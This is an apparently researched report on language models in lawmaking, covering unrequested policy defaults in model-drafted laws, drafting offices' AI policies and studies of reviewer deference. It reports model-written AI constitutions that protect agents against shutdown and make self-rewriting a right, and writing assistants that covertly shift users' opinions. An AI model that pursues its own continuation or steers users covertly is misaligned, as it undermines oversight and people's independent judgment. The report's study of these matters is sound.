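Even this model letter seems to miss two points. The instructions make offenders liable to a penalty but do not name who imposes it. Under the clause, the regulator "may" impose it, and the drafter describes this as simply reflecting the instructions, although the office's own guide reserves the form of enforcement for departments. The clause also requires any business that sells these drinks to people in England to report its total sales of them, although the drafter understood the aim to be a total for England only. The department could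 catch both points in the next round. These omissions suggest that a fair test of a language model would compare it with what human drafters actually do, because they don't mark every choice either.

Asking questions can also recover information lost earlier in the process. Suppose the transport ministry never learned about the volunteer firefighter, and its instructions exempt "fire engines" from the new limit. A drafter testing awkward cases might ask whether the exemption should depend on the vehicle or on the emergency. But the drafter relies on the ministry to know what happens in practice. If the consultation summary left out volunteers who drive their own cars, an official may reply that the exemption only needs to cover fire engines.

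### How human drafters shape policy

A drafter who returns questions is still not neutral, because the drafter chooses which questions to ask and supplies wording that stays in the bill unless somebody objects. An official with 22 paragraphs to answer by Friday may accept most of the provisional choices, much as reviewers of the Department for Transport's consultation tool kept most of the themes it proposed. A drafter who follows precedent by adding the usual right of appeal also imports a choice that earlier legislators made about other subjects.

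Shu-Yi Oei and Leigh Osofsky studied this influence in American tax law for *Constituencies and Control in Statutory Drafting* (2019). The government tax lawyers they interviewed described an older system in which members of Congress made the broad choices and a few specialists controlled the text. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes how this worked under Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period. Members might first agree on a bill in concept, without a text. Hussey then questioned committee staff about their choices, the consequences and the alternatives before he and a colleague, John Buckley, wrote the law.

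In the mid-1990s the House tax committee began to require legislative text before members worked through a bill. More proposals came from outside groups, more people controlled the wording, and text could be written before anyone had settled the policy. The tax scholar George Yin found that the committee's staff shrank sharply after 1994 and that a growing share of those involved were partisan.

The older system gave a few unelected lawyers a great deal of influence. The interviews show that specialists controlled how policy was turned into text, but not that they bent it toward their own views. Hussey also asked questions before the text was written, so the staff had a chance to answer them.

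Choosing how much detail to put in a law also affects policy. The EU's rules on product safety allow businesses to sell "only safe products". Manfred Kohler points out in the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel's journal, *The Loophole* (2025), that this does not settle how likely a hazard must be before a product counts as unsafe, or whether a manufacturer must allow for children playing with it. Courts can take decades to answer such questions, and judges may disagree. Kohler, who has spent most of a career on EU legislation, wants more detailed laws. A drafter who prefers short ones will leave more decisions to judges, and according to the UK guide, balancing completeness against simplicity is partly a matter of policy.

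Drafters can also send a policy back for rethinking. In Brecknell's Civil Service World article, De Mounteney, who heads the UK office, says that when something is very hard to draft, the policy behind it doesn't make sense.

No drafter simply transcribes what ministers want. Fidelity requires only that the drafter show policy choices to the person responsible for them. A model or a person could meet or fail this requirement, but a human drafter is easier to hold to it, because officials can ask months later why a clause contains "may" rather than "must", and the drafter can usually remember. A model can also give an explanation, but it may not be the real reason.

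### Bills that arrive already written

The US House office that drafts laws now receives many bills that congressional staff and outside groups wrote with Claude or ChatGPT. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (2026) summarizes a Politico investigation in which someone who has advised the office said its lawyers spend longer fixing these bills than writing them from scratch would take.

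One reason may be that the lawyers now receive a text instead of instructions. Suppose a bill defines "state" as the 50 states, which can exclude Washington, DC, and tribal nations from a federal program. The lawyer can't tell whether the member wants to exclude them or the model just used a common definition. Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, gave the example of money that could be a tax credit, deduction, exclusion or grant. These benefit different people, so correcting the text without asking would mean guessing at policy. The lawyer has to infer the policy decision from the wording, even though the staff member who typed the prompt may never have made that decision.

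The claim about time comes from one anonymous source. Warren Burke, the office's current head, gave it some support in March, when he testified that outside text often takes significantly longer to review, whether people or computers wrote it. The problem is older than language models, since lobbyists supplied draft bills long before chatbots did, but Burke also expected AI to add to the workload.

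The number of requests explains only part of the strain. The office received 23,239 in the first 13 months of this Congress, only 5.7% more than in the same part of the previous one. But it has 78 lawyers, and 58% of them have served less than ten years. In the previous Congress it prepared 30,494 bills, almost three times as many as members introduced. Politico found no case in which either chamber had voted on a bill written entirely by AI.

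TaxProf Blog suggests that the flood of AI drafts may be the endpoint of the long decline in expert drafting, because a prompt turns an idea directly into a bill. It also suggests that staff could make better use of a model by discussing the policy with it before and during drafting. That would imitate Hussey's questioning, but the model would defeat the purpose if it answered its own questions when the user didn't know the answers.

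### What drafting offices and parliaments say about AI

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organization of national parliaments, published guidelines on AI in December 2024 that recommend small pilots with clear benefits, strong human oversight and staff training. IPU (2024) advises parliaments to be "extremely cautious about introducing AI into core legislative systems" for now, and to try it first in a safe test environment on jobs such as summarizing texts. Yet parliaments have shared plans through the IPU for tools for drafting bills and managing amendments.

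The IPU lists five principles: human oversight, transparency, privacy, accountability and fairness. Fidelity to instructions is not one of them. Human oversight covers it only if the person overseeing the model knows which choices to look for.

From what they disclose, individual offices have mostly kept AI away from the wording of bills. In May 2026, Cabinet Office minister Nick Thomas-Symonds was asked whether the department had used AI to help draft legislation. He replied that officials most commonly use it to check, critique and question drafts (Parallel Parliament, *Cabinet Office*, 2026), which does not rule out other uses. His answer also covers officials across government, because individual departments generally write secondary legislation (Parallel Parliament, *Legislative Drafting*, 2026). It therefore reveals little about how the specialist office handles bills.

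Australia's legislative drafting office, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, said it was "only beginning to use AI" in its *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025). The 2026 policy of the same name still describes a trial. It lists routine administration, internal communications, and searching and summarizing as uses, but not drafting bills. It also names "policy and legal" as an area where the office uses or may use AI, and that category could include drafting.

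New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office has tested AI on explanatory notes, the summaries that explain to legislators what each clause of a bill would do. Catalyst's *NZ Parliamentary Counsel Office explores legislative drafting with AI*, an account by the company that built the prototype, reports that models did poorly with whole bills and better with one clause at a time. Larger models wrote better notes, but there was concern that drafters would trust them too much, so Catalyst let drafters compare several versions. A case study on Apolitical, a network for public servants, adds that the larger models' mistakes were harder to catch. The trial did not measure whether the tool saved time.

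Explanatory notes are a cautious place to start using language models, because an error in a note does not change the law. But they carry the same risks as consultation summaries, since a busy legislator may read the note and skip the clause. If the note leaves out an exception, that could change how the legislator votes.

Confidentiality limits which AI tools drafting offices can use. New Zealand kept its prototype on servers inside the country because draft bills are sensitive. In Washington, a designer of a House drafting tool complained to Politico that members and lobbyists can write bills with AI while lawyers in the House's drafting office can't use commercial models. By then the office had set up a staff group, with the House's authorization, to evaluate Microsoft Copilot for tasks such as legal research, according to The Next Web.

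The House office already has a program that shows how a bill would change existing law. If it cannot place an amendment with confidence, it returns an error. A good drafter treats an unclear instruction in much the same way, whereas a chatbot may fill the gap with plausible text.

Tech Policy Press reports that Italy's Chamber of Deputies has backed a project that summarizes amendments and checks bills against drafting standards, and that Brazil's Chamber is giving staff easier access to Claude, Gemini and GPT. AI appeals to small countries because they are chronically short of drafters. Michelle Daley, president of the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel, told the Jamaica Gleaner in *Drafting law in the age of AI* (2026) that AI is a tool that needs "a skilled artisan". AI has a further drawback in the Caribbean, where many laws are not readily available online.

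### Using models to find missing questions

Roy Lee, who drafts laws in Guernsey, asked a model for a law banning XL Bully dogs and received a credible draft with no obvious errors. But checking what a model has written doesn't show a drafter what it has left out. Lee has since tried using models to question instructions.

In a second article in the journal of the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel, Roy Lee describes asking 12 models what policy questions a drafter must settle before writing a law on citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public advise the government. A follow-up prompt asked each model for anything it had missed. Together the models raised 71 topics that Lee thought might deserve a provision. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 42 of them (59%), and the weakest found 25. When Lee repeated the test with 11 models and a law introducing a sales tax,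 the best found 52 of 71 topics and the weakest found 17.

Roy Lee turned the answers on citizens' assemblies into a checklist of 65 questions in about 15 hours. A similar list for a postal law had taken six weeks of reading about 15 years earlier. The time saving is plausible, but the comparison is rough because the subjects differed and today's search tools would probably make a drafter quicker even without a model.

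The best model's true share may be below 59%, because the 71 topics include only those that at least one model raised, and a question that all 12 missed does not count against any of them. One person decided which topics mattered. The models date from 2024, and current ones would very likely find more. The experiment did not include the obvious comparison, an experienced drafter working without AI.

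A list of questions is safer than a finished draft in one respect, because the policy team still has to supply the answers. But the questions can also steer the team. For example, "What should the maximum penalty be?" assumes there will be a penalty, and a department that works down the list may never ask whether it wants one.

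## How model-drafted legislation makes policy choices

An official who asks a model for a finished law, rather than a list of the policy questions the law must settle, leaves the model to answer those questions. If a repair law needs a number of days and the instruction doesn't give one, the model, which was trained to predict text, supplies a number that is common in similar texts. Those texts include statutes, but also contracts, landlords' templates and advice pages for tenants. Any leaning from the model's later training can also influence the choice.

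### Five subsections from six words

Suppose a minister's whole instruction is "landlords must repair serious damp quickly". (The example is invented, and so are the drafts.) A model returns this:

> 1. A landlord must repair serious damp within 28 days of receiving written notice from the tenant.
> 2. It is a defense for the landlord to prove that the tenant's conduct caused the damp.
> 3. The local council may impose a penalty of up to £5,000 on a landlord who fails to comply.
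> 4. The landlord may appeal to a tribunal within 21 days, and need not pay until it decides.
> 5. "Landlord" means a person who lets a home under a tenancy.

The minister supplied the beginning of the first subsection, and "28 days" is the model's reading of "quickly". Nearly everything else is an insertion.

| Choice | The model's draft | An alternative | Who gains from the model's version |
|---|---|---|---|
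| Who is a landlord? | Someone who lets a home under a tenancy | Anyone who takes rent | Owners who rent rooms to lodgers without a tenancy |
| Deadline | 28 days from written notice | 7 days from when the landlord learns of the damp | Landlords, especially if tenants report problems by phone |
| "Must" or "may" | The council may impose a penalty | The council must impose one | Councils with few inspectors, and the landlords in their areas |
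| Defenses | The tenant caused the damp | None | Landlords |
| Burden of proof | The landlord proves the cause | The tenant proves it | Tenants, who often can't afford a survey |
| Penalty | Up to £5,000, paid to the council | Lower rent until the repair | Councils, and large landlords who can absorb the cost |
| Who enforces? | The council | The council, or the tenant in court | Landlords whose council is slow to act |
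| Appeal | Landlords only | Tenants too, if the council does nothing | Landlords |

None of these choices is a legal mistake, and a minister could reasonably make any of them. The draft doesn't consistently favor one side, since the burden of proof helps tenants. But the effects of the choices combine. If a tenant reports black mold by phone, the 28 days never begin. If the tenant then writes and the landlord still does nothing, the council may decide that it has more urgent cases, and the tenant can't appeal. The effect of the minister's "must" in the first subsection therefore depends on the "may" in the third.

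The draft also doesn't define "serious", and a home that is damp because nobody ever insulated it may contain nothing to "repair". A court would have to settle both points, probably after the minister had left office.

### Asking for the same law twenty times

A single draft doesn't show which of its provisions were optional. An official can learn more by giving the model the same instruction many times, in separate conversations. Suppose that of 20 drafts, 13 set the deadline at 28 days, five at 14 days and two at "a reasonable time". Suppose also that all 20 let the landlord appeal and none lets the tenant challenge an inactive council. The deadline in any one draft would then be partly due to chance, but the one-sided appeal would be the model's default.

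An official who compares only a few drafts may miss a choice the model made. If a provision appears in a share p of all drafts, the chance that n drafts all contain it is pⁿ. For a defense that appears in 80% of drafts, an official who reads three has a 49% chance of seeing at least one without it, and an official who reads ten has an 89% chance. Comparing drafts will never reveal a provision that the model includes every time as a choice, so it also helps to reword the instruction or try another model.

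Agreement between drafts doesn't make a provision right. A lawmaker named Roe told The Economist (2026) about sometimes running a prompt ten or a hundred times to calibrate for the right answer. Repetition may catch an invented court case, because the model is unlikely to invent the same one every time. But if 90 of 100 runs give the same answer to a policy question, that shows only that the model has a strong tendency to give that answer.

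### What drafting experiments have tested

Nobody appears to have published this test for an ordinary law, with a count of the policy choices in each draft. The closest experiment is *Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026), in which models wrote constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents. In each session, one model played six or seven characters, including an idealist, a libertarian and a neutral secretary, who made proposals, debated and voted. Six families of models produced 40 constitutions with 627 clauses in total.

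All the constitutions shared a core, such as protection against arbitrary shutdown. Beyond that, the families had different priorities:

- Z-AI's model devoted 50% of its clauses to freedom of thought and expression, and GPT-OSS devoted 12%.
- Prohibitions and rules against harm made up about 20% of the clauses from DeepSeek and Gemini, but only about 8% of those from Mistral and Z-AI.

Someone who used only one model could easily have mistaken its priorities for what a constitution normally contains. The model families wrote fewer than seven constitutions each on average, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

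The order in which the characters spoke also affected the results. The software ordered them alphabetically by file name, which put a digital rights expert first in every session. That character supplied 36% of the clauses that Ricaud and Galushko could trace to a source, compared with around 15% for most of the others, although nobody had decided that digital rights should have extra influence.

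Some clauses contained exact numbers. One let an agent spend at most 2% of its daily computing allowance on copying itself, and required approval from 70% of a group called "resource-stewards" for anything beyond routine maintenance. One model produced these figures in a debate with itself, but their precision makes them look researched.

Where human law had no precedent, the models' drafts followed the closest familiar idea. They treated an agent's power to rewrite itself much like learning, and 41 of the 49 clauses on the subject made that power a right. None of the constitutions distinguished between learning from experience and changing one's own goals.

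Other clauses sounded complete but did not say who would apply them. Of 86 clauses on ending an agent, only 18 stated who may do it, and 27 required something like due process without naming anyone to judge the case. Ricaud and Galushko call this "hollowing", because the models use the language of a legal protection without providing the institution behind it. However, real constitutions often leave such details to ordinary laws, and the debate format may have left little room for them. The same omission would do more harm in the damp law, where a tenant's right to "a fair hearing" would mean little without a tribunal to hold one.

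Most other tests of legal drafting examine whether a text is competent, not whose policy it contains. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (Narayanan and Singh, 2026) proposes a test of contract clauses with 34 ways to fail, such as leaving out an essential exception or assuming the wrong country's law. The test doesn't average the scores for different qualities, because good prose could then make up for a fatal omission. Legislation should be tested as strictly, but the damp law's one-sided appeal isn't a defect of this kind. Tenants also don't get to negotiate the text, as the parties to a contract do.

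Models can also write the justification for a law. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), six models each explained the reasons for 15 changes to Romanian law, five times per change. A language model graded the 450 explanations from 1 to 5 on how close they came to the official ones. Three models averaged about 4.6, and the other three between 3.75 and 4.00. This ability is useful to an overworked aide, but it could make inserted provisions harder to notice, since a model that adds a provision can also write a plausible official reason for it.

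Evidence on which way models lean politically is mixed. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, asked models for policy recommendations on subjects such as immigration and Social Security, and found that every chatbot gave mostly left-leaning ones. Those models are old, and a language model graded the answers. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that 66 models agreed most with left-wing Swiss parties on a general questionnaire, but moved toward the center on actual Swiss referendums. A draft law is closer to a referendum question than to a questionnaire, so a model's general opinions may predict its drafts poorly.

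To look for an effect on real bills, Decker, in *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, ran AI-detection software on every bill from the current and previous US Congresses and on the Congressional Record. Decker also had Claude rate how liberal or conservative each text was. AI-written speeches were more socially progressive than other speeches from the same party, by about 30% of the gap between the parties. Decker found no such shift in substantive bills.

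This is some evidence that models haven't moved American legislation to the left. But Decker calls the analysis a first pass and has withdrawn a separate finding about staff. The House's drafting lawyers also rework many bills before members introduce them, which could remove both the model's choices and the signs that a model wrote the text. A change from 14 days to 28 would also barely affect a rating of how liberal a bill is.

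### Borrowed law

Lawmakers have always copied from each other. Legal scholars call borrowed laws legal transplants, and Ricaud and Galushko describe them as the main way law develops. A person who copies a law normally knows which country it comes from and can find out how it worked there. An official who drafts with a model may not know that the text is borrowed. In the constitution experiment, Mistral's model defined consent as "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", almost exactly as the EU's data protection law does.

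In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) measured which country's rules models use when the prompt doesn't name a country. They gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short topics, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", in English and in Chinese. A bilingual reader classified all 2,520 answers, and a second reader agreed on 83% of a sample. The table combines the published results for all seven models.

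| Language and instruction | US rules | China's rules | Another country's | Several countries' | General principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no added instruction | 24% | 4% | 1% | 46% | 25% |
| English, "Give only one answer" | 75% | 1% | 16% | 0% | 8% |
| Chinese, no added instruction | 1% | 51% | 0% | 12% | 35% |
| Chinese, "Give only one answer" | 2% | 53% | 1% | 0% | 43% |

Without an added instruction, the models usually responded to English topics by comparing countries or keeping to general principles. When they had to give a single answer, three-quarters of the answers used American rules. Drafting legislation is more like giving a single answer, because a bill can't list four countries' deadlines.

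Still, the 75% figure doesn't estimate how often a draft law would contain American rules, because an official who wants a bill will normally name the country or include other clues in the request. The risk is probably greatest for details that the official doesn't think of as varying by country. In many American states, for instance, a tenant can pay for a repair and deduct the cost from the rent. If a model added that remedy to the damp law, an official elsewhere might take it for standard practice and not check whether it fits local contract law.

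Wang and Suresh suggest that the training text is partly responsible, though their experiment can't show the cause. They note that only about 8% of the text used to train Meta's Llama 3 was in languages other than English. Small English-speaking jurisdictions are probably under-represented too, and training text likely includes far more of California's housing law than Jamaica's. Developers could test for this. *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark of how well models help people find information, penalizes answers that present American law as universal when the question doesn't mention the United States.

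The idea that models are making different countries' laws more alike is still conjecture. Nobody seems to have compared statutes from before and after officials began drafting with models. A study that did so would have to separate the models' influence from deliberate harmonization, as when EU countries write the same directive into their national laws.

The best evidence on which parts of a text converge comes from computer code. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 programs submitted to 285 online contests. Many of them set a "random seed", an arbitrary starting number that programmers rarely care about. About 42% of the programs with a seed used 42, a reference to a Douglas Adams novel, when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and 91.9% did by May 2026. Variable names and routine steps also became more alike, but the overall methods did not.

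Burtch's interpretation is that people tell the model which method to use and leave the other choices to it, so only those other choices converge. If legislation works the same way, ministers in different countries will still want different things, but their definitions, deadlines and appeal rights will grow more alike. But a repair deadline matters much more to a tenant than a random seed does to a programmer. Contestants also have a reason to be original, whereas drafters often prefer wording that other places already use.

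Similar laws make it easier for companies to operate across borships and for courts to learn from each other's cases. But a loophole in a common default would exist in every jurisdiction that adopted it. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) argues that if every legal body relies on the same system, their decisions can get worse overall, even though the system would help any one of them. Governments would also lose the chance to learn from differences between their laws. If one region gives landlords 14 days and its neighbor gives them 28, researchers can compare the results.

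### Governments that have tried it

The best-known early case is from Porto Alegre, Brazil, where the city council unanimously passed an ordinance in 2023 to stop the city from charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. After it took effect, Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who had proposed it, revealed that ChatGPT had written it from a short prompt. By Rosário's account, the draft contained two provisions that the prompt had not asked for. The city would have 30 days to replace a meter, and if it missed the deadline, the household would not have to pay its water bill. Rosário saw these additions and liked them, but the other councillors voted without knowing that a model had supplied them.

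The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan for using AI in lawmaking. In April 2025 it announced that AI would help write new laws and revise old ones, under a new cabinet unit, the Regulatory Intelligence Office. According to Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025), a database would combine laws with court judgments and information on public services, track the laws' effects on society, and suggest changes. The model would therefore influence which laws the government reconsiders and how it words them.

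Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea* reports that the UAE government hoped to issue legislation up to 70% faster. The government presented a white paper on the plan at Davos in January 2026, and Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* still described the plan as a vision. The government does not seem to have identified any law that the system drafted.

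In January 2026 ProPublica reported, based on department records and interviews with six staff members, that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft rule. He said "We want good enough" and wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

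At a demonstration the month before, the presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed some keywords into Gemini. It produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document that announces a planned rule, though one employee recalled that the text of the regulation seemed to be missing. The minister in the damp example at least specified a duty and who had to carry it out, but a few keywords contain almost no policy, so the model would have made practically every choice in any regulation it drafted from them.

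The presenter reportedly called most of the explanatory part of these documents "word salad", but courts look there for the agency's reasons. The department has lost more than 100 lawyers since Trump returned to office, so fewer people are left to notice a policy choice that no person deliberately made.

A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was still unpublished. Unless the department identifies the rule, outsiders can't compare the draft with the final version or find out which choices came from Gemini.

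In July 2025, The Washington Post reported on a leaked presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led. It proposed using an AI program to help eliminate half of all federal regulations. The program would draft the documents for each repeal, and lawyers would edit them. Repealing a rule involves policy choices, such as whether to keep an exemption that people rely on or how long to give them to adjust. The government has not eliminated half of its regulations, and there is no public count of the repeals that the program drafted.

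In legislatures, individuals have mostly adopted models on their own initiative. A Republican congressional aide told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) about using Microsoft's Copilot to write amendments to spending bills. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* (2026) relays a complaint that staff who draft with AI no longer have to "learn the issue as deeply". Knowing less about an issue makes a model's policy choices harder to catch, because someone who has never thought about who should bear the burden of proof won't notice that the draft assigns it to one side.

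Companies also sell drafting tools directly to governments. According to Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, FiscalNote says it has clients in all three branches of the US federal government but has not disclosed who uses PolicyNote, its tool that helps draft legislation. Transformer also reports that no regulation limits the use of AI to write laws. KCLU's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) reports that a state legislator wants to end the practice. A ban would be hard to enforce because lobbyists and campaign groups also supply bills and don't have to reveal how they wrote them.

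### The case for drafting with models

Many legislators have almost nobody to help them write laws. Noveck (2025) told Congress that its committees have roughly 40% fewer staff than in 1980, and that its research and budget bodies have shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s. State legislators often have even less help. A 2024 Supreme Court decision also made courts defer less to federal agencies, which puts more pressure on Congress to settle details itself.

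For them, the realistic alternative to a model's draft may be a lobbyist's. A landlords' association would probably have made the tenant prove what caused the damp. Models can also help legislators challenge what lobbyists tell them. Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative, told The Economist that checking lobbyists' claims with AI during hearings had exposed some lies. But a lobbyist's draft is easier to scrutinize, because a reader who knows the client knows which clauses to distrust. A model's defaults have no obvious beneficiary, so readers don't know where to look.

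The usual argument for drafting with models is speed, and it is strongest when officials use the time saved to compare options. A ministry could ask for one version of the damp law that favors tenants, one that favors landlords and one that suits councils with few inspectors, then show the minister where they differ. The minister would then have to choose knowingly between 14 and 28 days. Ricaud and Galushko similarly suggest combining several models, so that one may cover what another misses, though this costs more.

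Consistency checks carry less risk because the text already exists. A model can flag that a bill uses "landlord" in one section and "owner" in another, or that a new deadline clashes with an existing one. A false alarm takes a drafter a few minutes to check and doesn't change the law. Drafting offices can also test such uses fairly cheaply. New Zealand's drafting office worked with five companies on five prototypes in a six-month program, according to Catalyst.

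A model can also request missing information before it writes. *In With the Old* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model compares a person's text with a set of requirements, requests whatever is missing and adds the answers. This suits a court form, which has a known list of required elements. A new law has no such list, so the model could still fail to prompt the minister about lodgers, and the minister might not think of them either.

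## What human reviewers catch and miss

Governments usually respond to concerns about these tools by pointing out that a person checks the results. Officials approve Consult's themes, staff reviewed the models' work on Canada's AI strategy, and a minister can read a model's draft law before introducing it. The protection these checks give the public depends on what the reviewer compares the output with.

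### What the output alone can show

The speed limit and damp examples contain most of the problems a reviewer might face.

| Problem | Example | What the reviewer needs to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | A draft gives landlords 28 days in one clause and 14 in another | The output |
| False statement about the policy | A summary gives the proposed speed limit as 40 | The output and some knowledge of the proposal |
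| Odd clause | A penalty of £5 million for a damp wall | The output and common sense |
| Insertion in a summary | "Respondents favored a phased introduction" | The submissions |
| Omission | The volunteer firefighter is missing | The submissions |
| Tilt | Supporters get most of the space although opinion is evenly split | The submissions, or reliable counts |
| Unrequested default in a law | Only the landlord can appeal | The instructions |

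A careful reader can find the problems in the first three rows without opening another document. Hidden value injection mostly falls in the other four rows, where the text reads well.

Those four also differ in how much work they take. A reviewer can confirm that somebody proposed a phased introduction by finding one submission that did, but would have to go through all 50,000 to establish that nobody did, or that the summary omits nothing important.

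Defaults in a draft law are easier to find because the instructions are short. A reviewer can go through the damp law clause by clause and mark whatever the minister's six-word instruction does not support. The reviewer will find additions this way, but not issues missing from both texts, such as what happens when the council ignores a tenant's complaint.

### Checking answers the model has already given

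Reviewers who have the source text in front of them can still be swayed by the model's answer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this on a task very similar to theme mapping. They took 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccines, and had five paid workers assign themes to each. One group worked without help. The other groups saw themes that a language model had suggested, in one of three forms:

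- a line of text below the excerpt
- the same line with a note that the suggestions came from AI
- highlighting on the answer form, much like the boxes Consult ticks in advance.

The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with a second model and with conversations from Boston. In total, 410 people took part.

The workers took many of the suggestions, which significantly changed how often each theme appeared. The models also scored significantly better against labels from people who had seen the suggestions. Each of these labels needed the support of at least three of the five workers, so adding reviewers doesn't remove an influence they all share.

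Workers on the New York excerpts took longer with suggestions, averaging 66 to 91 seconds each compared with 54 seconds without them, although some of the extra time went on a question about how useful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions also felt more confident in their answers. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as everyone else, so they were apparently paying attention, but their answers still moved toward the model's.

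Many of the excerpts had more than one reasonable answer, so the shift doesn't prove that the labels got worse. The suggestions came from GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which are now old. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but reviewers might then be less alert to the remaining ones. Schroeder and colleagues cite an experiment in which analysts who saw a model's topics produced different topic lists from analysts who didn't. Officials who start from a tool's list of themes are in a similar position.

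The effect is easier to measure when every answer is clearly right or wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had 175 students diagnose an invented disease by judging whether pictures of tissue contained more dark cells or more light ones. A supposed AI system gave advice on 60 pictures and was right about all of them except the ten that had 40% dark cells. Students saw the picture and the advice together, so they could have spotted every error by looking at the picture.

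| What the students were told about the AI | Errors when its advice was wrong | Errors on pictures with 60% dark cells, where its advice was right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 6% |
| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 5% |

The warning seems to have helped, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The difference between the top and bottom groups was statistically significant only in the second half of the assisted task, and the difference between the two ways of wording the same fact could be due to chance. In a later experiment, people who received a general warning and wrong advice still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

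The students who got no warning later estimated that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, reasonably close to the true 17%. They had noticed its mistakes and still followed it more often than the other groups. They also had all the evidence they needed on the screen, unlike an official who reads a summary without the submissions.

### Writing assistants with an opinion

Someone who drafts with a model has to review its suggestions while also forming an opinion. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment with GPT-3 in which 1,506 people were asked to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant influenced both the opinions in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and their answers to a survey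 afterwards.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a follow-up that several of the same researchers published using newer models. In the first of two experiments, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Those whose autocomplete favored testing ended up nearly half a point more favorable to it on a five-point scale than people who wrote without help. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

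The second experiment involved 1,097 people and four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person's opinion moved. Opinions again shifted toward the assistant's position, and most people considered its suggestions balanced. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so it is unclear how long the new opinions last.

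These assistants were deliberately biased, but officials' writing tools normally aren't. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary versions of Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT. In the study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. A model then wrote its own version from the person's notes, full paragraph or rating of the proposal, and the person had to edit that version until it reflected their opinion.

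People edited only 23% of the models' paragraphs, and mostly made small changes. They preferred the model's version to their own in 63% of cases, often because they thought it expressed their opinion better. But when about 10,000 readers rated both versions without knowing which was which, the AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 3.7 points less angry on scales of 0 to 100. They also made the writers seem more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities rated.

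The changes were smaller but still present when the model only improved or rewrote the person's own paragraph. Most writers said they would not want AI to make their political views seem more extreme.

In a follow-up with 669 people, Röttger and colleagues showed some of them a warning before they edited the text and again before they chose a version. One warning was that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the text or which version they preferred. In another experiment, telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the exaggeration either.

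Paid participants with little at stake may edit less than an official whose department will publish the text. But the participants knew what they thought and had just written it down. An official who checks a summary of other people's opinions is less likely to notice that it makes those people sound calmer or more certain than they were.

The warnings may have worked better in the medical task because the students could look at the picture again and count the cells. People writing about fracking had no correct answer to check against. If this explanation is right, telling an official that "AI can be biased" will help more when the official also has the submissions and time to consult them.

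### How much checking happens in practice

The most detailed record of review times comes from the Incubator for AI's evaluation of Consult on disability benefits. The median check took 19 seconds, and reviewers completed 78% of checks in under a minute. Most of the responses were short, so a quick check was not necessarily careless. Responses that took 10 to 20 seconds to check averaged 33 words, which most adults can read in about eight seconds. That left a few seconds to compare the response with the list of themes, which averaged at least eight per question.

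Reviewers spent longer on longer responses. Even in checks that took less than five seconds, they changed an average of 0.4 themes, so they weren't approving everything automatically. The 125 reviewers did about 105,000 checks in the two main phases, roughly 840 each, but the Incubator doesn't report whether they made fewer changes as they got tired.

Those reviewers had the easiest kind of check, with one response and its themes on the same screen. The Department for Transport's reviewers had to judge whether CAT's whole list of themes fitted a sample of responses. Reviewing 100 responses took them between 45 minutes and five hours. The department makes a formal check of the later theme mapping optional because it would rather staff reviewed the themes and read responses while writing the report. This is sensible, but a team that skips the mapping check won't know how accurate the tool was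 on its own consultation.

Reviewers' own accounts of how carefully they check are not a good substitute for such records. In *Human or machine?*, a 2026 study of people who edit translations, 93% of the 60 participants said they check a text more carefully when they believe AI wrote it. Many participants in Röttger and colleagues' experiments might have said the same, yet they left most of the AI text unchanged.

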